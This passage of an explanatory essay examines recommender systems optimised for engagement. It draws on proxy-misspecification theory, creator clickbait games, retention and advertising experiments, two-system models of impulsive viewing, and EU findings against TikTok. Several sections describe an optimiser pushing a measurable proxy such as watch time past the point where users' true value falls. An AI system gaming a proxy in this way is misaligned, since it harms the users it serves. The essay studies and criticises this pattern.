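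The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, true value is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and wellbeing reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. The loss of true value is modest because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero.

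### Sixteen waking hours

A simpler example has only one resource, the 16 hours that a person is awake. Let $t$ be the hours spent on a platform and $w$ the hours for everything else, so that $t+w=16$. True value is

$$U=\ln t+\ln w$$

where the logarithms give both uses of time diminishing returns. The proxy is $t$ alone.

| Hours on platform | Hours for everything else | True value |
|---|---|---|
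| 2 | 14 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.16 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.71 |

The user gains by going from two hours to eight, and a company that cited this as proof of its product's value would be right. The next four hours do harm, but the user is still better off at 12 hours than at two, so a comparison with the starting point would show a benefit. The platform logs only the first column, which rises throughout.

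With one minute left for everything else, true value is about −1.3, and with one second it is about −5.4. "Arbitrarily worse off" means that true value keeps falling without limit as the remaining time approaches zero. The example meets the theorem's conditions if the two attributes are $\ln t$ and $\ln w$, since each of these can fall without limit.

The peak is at eight hours only because the formula weights both uses of time equally, an assumption that favours the platform. If everything else matters 15 times as much, true value is $\ln t+15\ln w$ and peaks at one hour. The theorem guarantees that a peak exists, but its position depends on the person.

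### Creators who compete for engagement

In the examples so far, the recommender does all the optimising. But creators also respond to its goal, and this can hurt users even when nobody spends an extra minute on the platform. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality $q$ to put into it and how many tricks $g$, such as clickbait or outrage. Users like quality and dislike tricks, yet both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to raise it. In one version of the model,

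$$\text{user's value}=q-\frac{g}{\tau}+\alpha,\qquad \text{engagement}=q+g$$

where $\tau$ is the user's tolerance for tricks and $\alpha$ is the value of an item made with no effort, compared with leaving. A unit of quality costs the creator 1 and a unit of tricks costs $\gamma$, which is less than 1. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those worth at least zero to the user, because users walk away from anything worse.

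Suppose that tricks take no effort, $\tau=5$ and $\alpha=1$. If the platform picks items at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so everyone makes effortless items and the user gets a value of 1. If it ranks by engagement, a creator can add 5 units of tricks, raising engagement to 5 and reducing the user's value to zero. A rival can win with half a unit of quality and 7.5 units of tricks, for an engagement of 8, but the user's value is still zero. Competition improves the content, but creators use each improvement to add more tricks.

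Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds generally when all users have the same tolerance. If $\alpha$ is positive, engagement ranking gives users strictly less value than random ranking does. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, both give them zero. With two kinds of user, either ranking can give users more value. In a version of the model based on watch time, they construct cases in which engagement ranking gives users more value than random ranking, and these rely on the two tolerances being fairly close together. With tolerances far apart, they construct cases in which it gives them less. A likely reason is that creators who want to keep less tolerant users have to use fewer tricks, which leaves more tolerant users with some value. When the groups are far apart, creators target one group at a time and can use as many tricks as that group will tolerate.

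Immorlica and colleagues also find in their model that when tricks take no effort and users are alike, users consume as much quality under engagement ranking as they would if the platform could rank by quality directly, even though they get zero value from it. They find that the average quality users consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks. They suggest that publishing ranking formulas, as Twitter did, might therefore improve quality, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

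Their model also predicts that high-quality items will tend to contain more tricks. They checked this against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their feeds. They treated the author's apparent anger as a trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor support for the model because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation could simply mean that angry posts attract likes.

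In the model, ranking by engagement can also do worse than ranking by quality on the platform's own measure, total engagement. This can happen when there are many kinds of users whose tolerances are far apart, because splitting the audience leaves creators with little reason to invest in quality. If users are identical, ranking by engagement does at least as well as ranking by quality.

### If users can leave

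In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the user cannot leave while the optimiser removes everything the proxy omits, but real people delete apps. This is a serious objection to the claim that users can end up "arbitrarily worse off", because someone who leaves once the platform becomes worse than the alternative can't lose more than the difference between the platform's original value to them and the alternative's.

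But the option to leave only guarantees a user as much value as her best alternative. Suppose the person in the 16-hour example would quit for an alternative worth 3.33. A platform that maximised time without losing her would stop at 14 hours, where her value is 3.33, and she would lose all the gain over the alternative that she had at eight hours. Immorlica and colleagues get the same result in a game that lets users leave. Their users judge every item perfectly and never accept one worth less than zero, but competition for engagement can still leave them with zero value. The option to leave therefore limits the harm to lost benefit, at least for harms that users can notice and attribute to the platform.

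Competition between platforms could do more, because a rival that offered a better balance would give users more reason to leave. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, tested this in a simulation. Agents in a network played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Recommenders suggested new neighbours to agents whose current neighbours cheated. Agents wanted more suggestions when there was more cheating, so a recommender rewarded for use could benefit from it. These engagement maximisers generally produced worse outcomes than recommenders trained to promote cooperation. When recommenders competed, the simulated society was generally better off than with engagement maximisers or with no recommendations. This mildly supports the objection, but the simulation did not include the friends and followers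 that make real platforms hard to leave.

Leaving also does little to protect other people's values. Someone who enjoys an app has little reason to quit over its harm to community life, since one person's departure wouldn't change that harm. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues compare such cases to externalities in economics, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

A more serious version of the objection is that users control their own time. In the theorem, the optimiser sets the state of the world directly, but a recommender can't set $t$. A person who knew her own interests would use the platform for eight hours and then stop, whatever came next in the feed. The 16-hour example applies to real platforms only if a feed can keep people past the point where they would rather stop. That is a claim about self-control and misread behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

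### If companies revise the goal

The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy, but platforms have repeatedly changed theirs, from clicks to watch time to mixtures that include survey answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree that revising the proxy matters, and they prove how it can help.

They first assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when this frees resources for the ones in its proxy. The designer then chooses the $J$ attributes with the highest current sensitivities and builds a proxy that values them correctly and treats the others as constant. For small enough changes, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true value. If the designer keeps updating the proxy in this way before the world changes too much, true value keeps rising until the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy.

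In the 16-hour example, the sensitivities of platform time and other time are $1/t$ and $1/w$. At two hours on the platform, these are 0.5 and about 0.07, so another hour on the platform is worth far more than another hour off it, and maximising $t$ is the right goal. At eight hours the sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop maximising $t$. A designer who knew both sensitivities could safely use a crude proxy for a long time.

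The platform's log doesn't contain $1/w$. To know when to switch, the company has to learn what an hour of sleep or friendship is worth to its users, which it didn't need to know while it used the proxy. Updates also have to keep pace with the optimiser. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues write that companies revise goals in practice by noticing a problem, training a model to recognise it from labelled examples, and then adjusting the ranking. This takes months if not years, often starts after the problem is widespread, and tends to address problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. The researchers call the process "fundamentally reactive" and warn that a fix can create a problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimising for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may increase addiction. Facebook added "meaningful social interactions" to its goals in 2017 and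 2018 as a proxy for wellbeing, but by the time of the researchers' paper it had published no data on whether wellbeing had improved.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimiser that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the 16-hour example, this would mean leaving $w$ at 14 hours, so time on the platform could not grow. A company could accept that rule only if it stopped treating such growth as success.

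### If optimisation stops early

The theorem describes the eventual outcome but does not specify when it would occur, and no platform pushes its proxy to the limit. Lerman cites about 1.5 hours a day on social media for American teenagers. Even if that grew by 10% a year, it would take more than 17 years to reach eight hours.

Users can be harmed long before the limit, since losses begin at the peak. With equal weights, a teenager at 1.5 hours is still far below the peak and gains from every extra minute. If everything else matters 15 times as much, she passed the peak half an hour ago. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite other AI safety researchers who argue that harm will grow if systems get better at optimising while people get no better at correcting their goals. That argument is about how harm will change over time, so it can't show whether today's users are past the peak.

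The examples so far leave out that a recommender can also make each hour better. Suppose better matching makes each hour on the platform 20% more valuable, so that true value becomes $\ln(1.2t)+\ln w$. This adds 0.18 to true value, enough to offset more than three hours of use past the peak. Better matching could therefore outweigh a good deal of overuse, and a critic who counts only the lost hours will overstate the damage. But if the goal is time alone, the system is rewarded for improving those hours only when the improvement makes people stay longer.

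## The view that engagement, measured over the long run, tracks what people value

Defenders of engagement-maximising systems argue that no company can keep people coming back for years without giving them something they value. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument under oath on 18 February 2026, in a Los Angeles case brought by a 20-year-old woman who says she became addicted to Instagram as a child. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes his basic assumption that "if something is valuable, people will do it more". He said Meta had stopped giving teams targets for time spent and aimed instead to create value that would keep users over the long term. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said the change happened "sometime during 2017", according to *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*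 (Lee, 2026). The woman's lawyers used internal documents to dispute this account.

Zuckerberg assumes that value leads to use. Treating a rise in use as evidence of value requires the converse, that people seldom use something more unless it is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that he didn't think it applied (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

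He did offer a reason to believe the converse, which is that good and bad use have different results over time. He testified that it isn't good for Meta "in the long term" if people are unhappy with what they are doing on an app or use it more than they want to.

### Why retention might track value

One argument for this view is that choices contain information that surveys lack. Someone who spends an hour on Instagram gives up an hour of something else, while answering a survey takes almost no effort, however weak the preference behind the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that survey answers change with the wording of the question, that people rarely choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale, and that one platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. People may also know what suits them better than they can explain it.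 A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift might give them two stars even though they were what she needed.

The other part is that more people eventually abandon a service when it gets worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, gives the example of a search engine with worse results. People search more at first, because they have to try again, but more of them eventually give up on it. Microsoft tested this on Bing by deliberately making results less relevant. Users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often, according to a summary in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms.

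A small calculation shows how abandonment could discipline a company. If users spend $m$ minutes a day on an app and a share $c$ of them leaves each month, the average user stays for $1/c$ months and spends a total of

$$\frac{30\,m}{c}\ \text{minutes}$$

Suppose version A of an app gets 40 minutes a day from each user and loses 5% of its users each month, while version B gets 44 minutes and loses 6%. Users spend an average of 400 hours on A before they leave, and about 367 on B. A two-week test would favour B by almost 10%. Averaged over everyone who started, daily use is higher for A only after nine months, and total use only after about two years. A company that looks far enough ahead would choose A, which users are less inclined to leave.

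Companies try to account for long-term outcomes. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, describe a shift from short-term engagement towards outcomes such as return visits, even though these are hard to trace to any single recommendation. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports substantial gains from a podcast recommender designed to improve outcomes weeks or months later.

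Optimising for retention also changes how much weight each kind of behaviour gets. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that effortful and intentional acts, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. Users deliberate more over these acts, so a company that sets its weights to maximise retention should get somewhat closer to what users would prefer on reflection.

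### Experiments in which restraint paid

Short tests tend to favour showing more ads, because more ads bring in more money immediately. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), an early demonstration from Google's search advertising team, examined whether people who saw many poor ads would learn to ignore ads in general.

The immediate effect of a change hid the smaller effect of learning. To separate the two, one group of users saw a changed set of ads for about three months while another saw the usual set. Both groups then saw identical ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

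To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers ran a second experiment that picked new users every day and showed them the changed ads for that day only. These people saw the same ads as the long-term group but had a normal history, so comparing the two again isolated the learning. Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly along the curve

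$$L(t)=L_\infty\,(1-e^{-\lambda t})$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is its final size and $\lambda$ is a learning rate common to all ten. Good ads made people more willing to click, and poor ads made them less willing. If a company shows 20% more ads and people become 20% less willing to click on each, clicks end up 4% lower ($1.2\times0.8=0.96$). Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited.

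Facebook got a similar result with notifications. In a test that lasted more than a year, which the company described in 2022, it sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on Facebook at first but more than the control group after a year. At Instagram, choosing notifications by predicted clicks favoured people who would have opened the app anyway, so engineers built a model of how much difference each notification makes. Meta (2022) reported that this substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalising repetitive notifications reduced the number further and raised the share people clicked.

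The most direct tests changed how feeds ranked low-quality content. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

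Concern about retention has sometimes led companies to treat users better even when this lowered short-run engagement, though this seems rare. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe largely agreed that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run ones, and that the exceptions are mostly in areas such as content quality and pricing. In 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

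What changes more often is the size of the effect. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows the same kind of curve as Google's ads, a one-week test shows only

$$1-2^{-7/30}\approx 15\%$$

of the eventual effect. Short tests also include few infrequent users and nobody who has already left, the very people whose behaviour the abandonment argument relies on. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

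If reversals are as rare as the participants believe, a company that optimises retention will launch nearly the same changes as one that optimises engagement over a fortnight, so switching to retention can't correct much. Retention could track what people value well only if short-run engagement already tracked it fairly well.

### Later advertising studies

Later studies found that users of social feeds respond much less to the number of ads than the Google result might suggest. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, recently 0.5% of the total. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) use this experiment in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* to estimate that 10% more ads would reduce time spent by only 0.9% on Facebook and 0.4% on Instagram.

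*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an independent experiment on 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of ads for one group, whose active time rose by only 6% over six weeks. The effect on a broader index of engagement stayed small over nineteen weeks, and there was little sign that ads had been driving people to competitors.

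Weak responses could mean that Facebook can make its product worse without losing many people, or that users don't much mind the ads. To distinguish between these explanations, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked 53,166 users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports the view that users don't much mind the ads, though five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study.

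The same study complicates any defence based on time spent. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without ads but valued it almost as much, and the researchers cite their own earlier work, which found that time spent and consumer welfare were only weakly correlated. However, if the valuation had also been 9.4% lower, the drop would have been about $3.00, just within the study's margin of error, so the result can't quite rule out that value falls in proportion to time. Heavier users also asked for more money to leave Facebook, as defenders of the view would expect.

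Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced people's ads with ads chosen for someone else. Active time eventually fell by 13%, but the amount of money users wanted for giving up Facebook did not detectably change.

### Estimates of what users gain

Other studies estimate *consumer surplus*, which is what something is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) uses a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products ranked for them personally, while the rest all saw the same list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. Using a model of shoppers' choices, the researchers inferred that the algorithm gave some weight to profit but that shoppers still gained substantially. They suggest that retailers have a reason to serve customers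 well because they want to keep them.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) provides longer-run evidence from a two-year experiment on 9 million consumers at Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber worked. Consumers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Korganbekova and Zuber estimate that making the algorithm discard browsing history after seven idle days would lower consumer welfare from $25 to $20.

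These are good results for recommenders, and the data on returns make them more convincing. Shoppers can send back purchases they regret, and the retailer records this. Feeds have no equivalent data, because users cannot return the time they spent.

Goodman and colleagues paid a representative sample of people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones. A smaller drop in use for a given payment indicates that users valued the time more. The researchers estimate an average consumer surplus of about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram, after subtracting the nuisance of ads, which they put at $0.70 and $0.20. They worked for Meta in an antitrust case, though Meta did not fund the paper. Their Facebook average comes to about $100 a month, three times the valuation in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, though the latter is a median.

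Even the lower figure is a large benefit for a free product. But both methods infer value from people's reluctance to give something up, and a person who was hooked on an app would be reluctant too. The estimates assume that people's choices reveal what they value, so they can't be used to test that assumption. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it makes no precise claims about welfare because the same choice can have different implications for welfare depending on the reason behind it.

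### Habit and the cost of leaving alone

Retention is informative only if leaving is easy and people who regret their use actually leave. Let $v$ be what a platform is worth to a user over some period, $o$ the value of her best alternative, and $k$ the cost of switching. She stays whenever

$$v\ \ge\ o-k$$

If she loses nothing by leaving, staying shows that the platform is at least as good for her as the alternative. If $k$ is large, she may stay even though she would be considerably better off elsewhere. The inequality also applies only if she makes a decision, which habit can prevent.

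Someone who opens an app forty times a day doesn't weigh its value each time. She may wish she used it less and still be using it a year later, and her return visits will look the same as a contented user's. Longer experiments don't solve this, because a change that strengthens a habit can keep raising retention for as long as the habit lasts. For example, when YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, the number of daily viewers rose, and the effect grew over more than four months. Viewers may have increasingly liked the variety, or visiting may have become more habitual.

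In the notification test, sending fewer notifications eventually raised use of the app. This is some evidence against a simple explanation based on habit, since notifications prompt people to open the app. But irrelevant notifications, poor ads and clickbait annoy people immediately, so the experiments mostly show that companies gain in the long run by removing irritations. It is harder to tell whether companies also gain by removing things that people enjoy at the time and regret later. YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos provides the closest evidence on this, and its result supports the view that long-run engagement tracks what people value.

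The other obstacle is that people on a social network would have to leave without their friends. Suppose that each member of a group of friends values being on a platform together at 2, leaving alone at 0, and leaving together at 3. Nobody leaves, so retention is perfect, yet everyone would be better off if they all left. Goodman and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook users do benefit from one another's use. In their own experiment, 39% of the time no longer spent on Facebook went to offline activities, so people have other things to do, but using an app less is much easier than losing touch with the people on it. Retention should therefore be better evidence of value at Netflix, where subscribers decide whether to keep paying and leave no friends behind if they cancel, than at Instagram.

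### Evidence that would decide

The most direct test would be for a platform to ask a random sample of users whether they wish they spent less time on it. A year later, it could compare the share who had left among those who said yes and among equally heavy users who said no. Retention contains information about regret if the first group left much more often, but not if both groups left at the same rate.

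Longer experiments would help if they measured more than behaviour. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregated results and submit to independent audits. Adding surveys of reflective preferences would show whether users endorse the changes that raise retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their surveys about individual posts correlated with long-term retention. Predicted answers to other surveys did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

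To test whether people stay on a platform because their friends are there, researchers would have to pay whole groups of friends to leave together for a time, and pay other people to leave individually. If the groups stayed away far more often once the payments stopped, they would have kept using the platform largely because their friends were there, and that much of their use would not be evidence that the feed served them well.

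## The view that behaviour is misread as preference

The arguments for retention rest on the assumption that users make an informed and deliberate decision to stay or leave. According to another view, much of what people do on a platform is neither informed nor deliberate, so a company that infers their wishes from their behaviour will serve them badly even if it wants to help them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues this with a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare.

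They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl looks the same to the host, but refilling it is probably right.

### Two systems in one person

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, and two systems within the user control whether they continue. The impulsive system ("system 1") reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability $p$, the item appeals to this system, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective system ("system 2") decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content.

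After each item, the user's reflective system still wants more with probability $q$, called the content's *span*. While it wants more, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth $W$ per item.

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app. It opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile, including any items the user will watch on impulse after having had enough.

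A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v-W$. The second lasts until an item fails to tempt the impulsive system, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs the user $W$. The expected true value $S$ and the expected session length $T$ are

$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

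If the first expression is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The platform observes $T$ but not $S$. That wouldn't matter under the kind of conditions revealed preference assumes, with $p$ zero and $\bar v$ fixed, because sessions could then grow longer only if people wanted more.

### Two changes that look the same

Suppose each item is worth 3 while the user wants it, and other activities are worth 1 per item. The platform tests two changes to its content. One raises the moreishness from 0.8 to 0.9, and the other raises the span by the same amount.

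| Version | Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Items wanted | Items after that | Session length | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Both changes lengthen sessions by 56%, so a company that judged changes by session length would launch either of them. One removes most of the benefit the user got from the app, while the other more than doubles it.

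The full distribution of session lengths wouldn't distinguish the two new versions either, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged. This is a problem for critics of platforms too, because long sessions alone are no evidence that people are hooked.

If the platform keeps raising the moreishness, sessions approach 15 items. Just above $p=10/11$, or about 91%, the reflective system expects a loss and the user stops coming. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value.

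Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what grips them. Suppose the platform starts at $p=0$, where each item is worth 3, and value per item rises by 0.08 for every ten percentage points of moreishness. As $p$ goes from zero to 50%, sessions grow from 5 items to 6 and true value rises from 10 to 11. Beyond 50%, as in the 16-hour example, value falls as engagement rises, until sessions reach almost 19 items and true value is zero.

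Engagement can mislead even without impulse, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. With $p$ at zero, halving the value per item to 1.5 and raising the span to 0.9 doubles sessions from 5 items to 10 but reduces true value from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value.

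They also prove that maximising engagement does users little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 10% and average values all lie within 0.1 of 3. A user whose best possible feed lasts five items and is worth about 10 then loses at most about 1.3. In this model, a platform that maximises engagement can therefore be harmless, but no one can establish that from session lengths.

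### Visits, breaks and autoplay

Platforms also have data on who visits. In this model, that is the most useful of their other data, because the reflective system decides whether to visit. People differ in how much their alternatives to the app are worth. In the example, the original version attracts everyone whose other activities are worth less than 1.67 per item. The more moreish version lowers that cutoff to 1.07, and the version with the longer span raises it to 2.14. A company that counted visitors as well as minutes would therefore see people leave after the first change and arrive after the second.

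This gives some support to the defenders of retention. But it assumes that the reflective system decides to start every visit, whereas some visits start from habit or with a video from a friend, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave for future work. The model also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth, so on average nobody ends up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. People who underestimate how long they will stay could end up worse off.

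Interface changes can help users and also reveal what kind of content a platform has. The model treats a suggested break as an item that has little value, tempts nobody and leaves the user's appetite for content intact. Suppose that every tenth item, on average, is a break that is worth nothing and takes as long as a video. In the more moreish version, sessions shrink by 30%, from 14 items to 9.8, and true value rises from 1 to 5.2. In the version with the longer span, sessions shrink by only 2%, from 14 items to 13.7, and true value rises from 16 to 16.3. Adding breaks therefore distinguishes the two versions, which session length alone could not do because sessions without breaks were equally long in both.

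Autoplay has the opposite effect because it removes a moment when the user might stop to think. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the company should rely less on engagement when ranking gossip.

The number of options on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive system, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. But more options let people find something better. In the simulations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it is lower.

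They also suggest comparing engagement with survey answers, but warn against simply minimising the time people regret, since a platform nobody used would score perfectly. They did not test any of these suggestions on real users.

### Temptation and the alternative to watching

The two-system model is about when people stop. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask what they pick. Each option has an *enrichment* $u$, its real value to the user, and a *temptation* $v$, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

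$$\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on enrichment. The options include whatever the user could be doing off the platform.

As an illustration, take a user with $\lambda=0.25$ and some options of the kinds that Anwar and colleagues discuss, with invented numbers.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular-science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
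| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Off the platform: gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: exam revision | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the informational video achieves nothing, because the user will gamble anyway, and the popular-science show is the best recommendation. If the alternative is revision, any of the three videos would draw the user away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing. A system that ranks by predicted clicks recommends the cat video in both cases.

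A platform can't serve people just by recommending what they say is best. One of the researchers, for example, once rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full information about users and their alternatives should recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, accounting for how likely the user is to choose it and what the user would do otherwise. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this rule did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the items on it, because it kept users away from those alternatives.

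The researchers also used 32 million real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they tested their method on simulated viewers. The data didn't include which films people had been offered, so the researchers simulated those offers, used them to estimate how tempting each film was, and built the viewers from the estimates. The result shows only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. Anwar and colleagues add that their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to feeds where seeing an item and consuming it are almost the same thing. TikTok is closer to the second kind.

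### How much effort it takes to steer a feed

Users who know that their behaviour trains the recommender could behave differently. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to think. In his model, the user's reflective system determines whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive system determines for how long. One example is a user who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the user listening longer, so a recommender that maximises engagement tends to play them.

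The user can refuse the songs, but refusing means giving up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Let $r_b$ be the reward from calm music and $r_a$ the smaller reward from the songs. When users with the same wish are too few to change what the algorithm recommends by default, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks ahead by more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

recommendations. If the rewards are 10 and 5, the user has to look two recommendations ahead. If they are 10 and 8, it takes five, and if they are 10 and 9, it takes ten. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one the user wants. Users who don't look far enough ahead give in every time, and the algorithm goes on recommending the songs.

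A small, deliberate signal makes steering easier. Suppose the platform adds a button that takes 1 unit of effort to press, and that the songs hold the user twice as long as calm music. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user then has to look 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five. The button works because the user can state a preference without refusing the songs completely. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies and responds optimally, so steering is probably harder for real users. The button is also useless if the platform gives it little weight.

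### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission has made two accusations against TikTok that closely resemble parts of this theory. Both fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argues that some of these features put users' brains into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. In the two-system model, this raises $p$. The Commission also accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss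 and wants the company to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

On 6 November, the Commission addressed what TikTok's feed infers from viewing. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release, according to which the system treats repeatedly watching or liking videos about weight loss or body image as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, as well as internal documents and data. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own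 rules, and argued that these do harm through repetition. The Commission wants recommendations to depend on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time.

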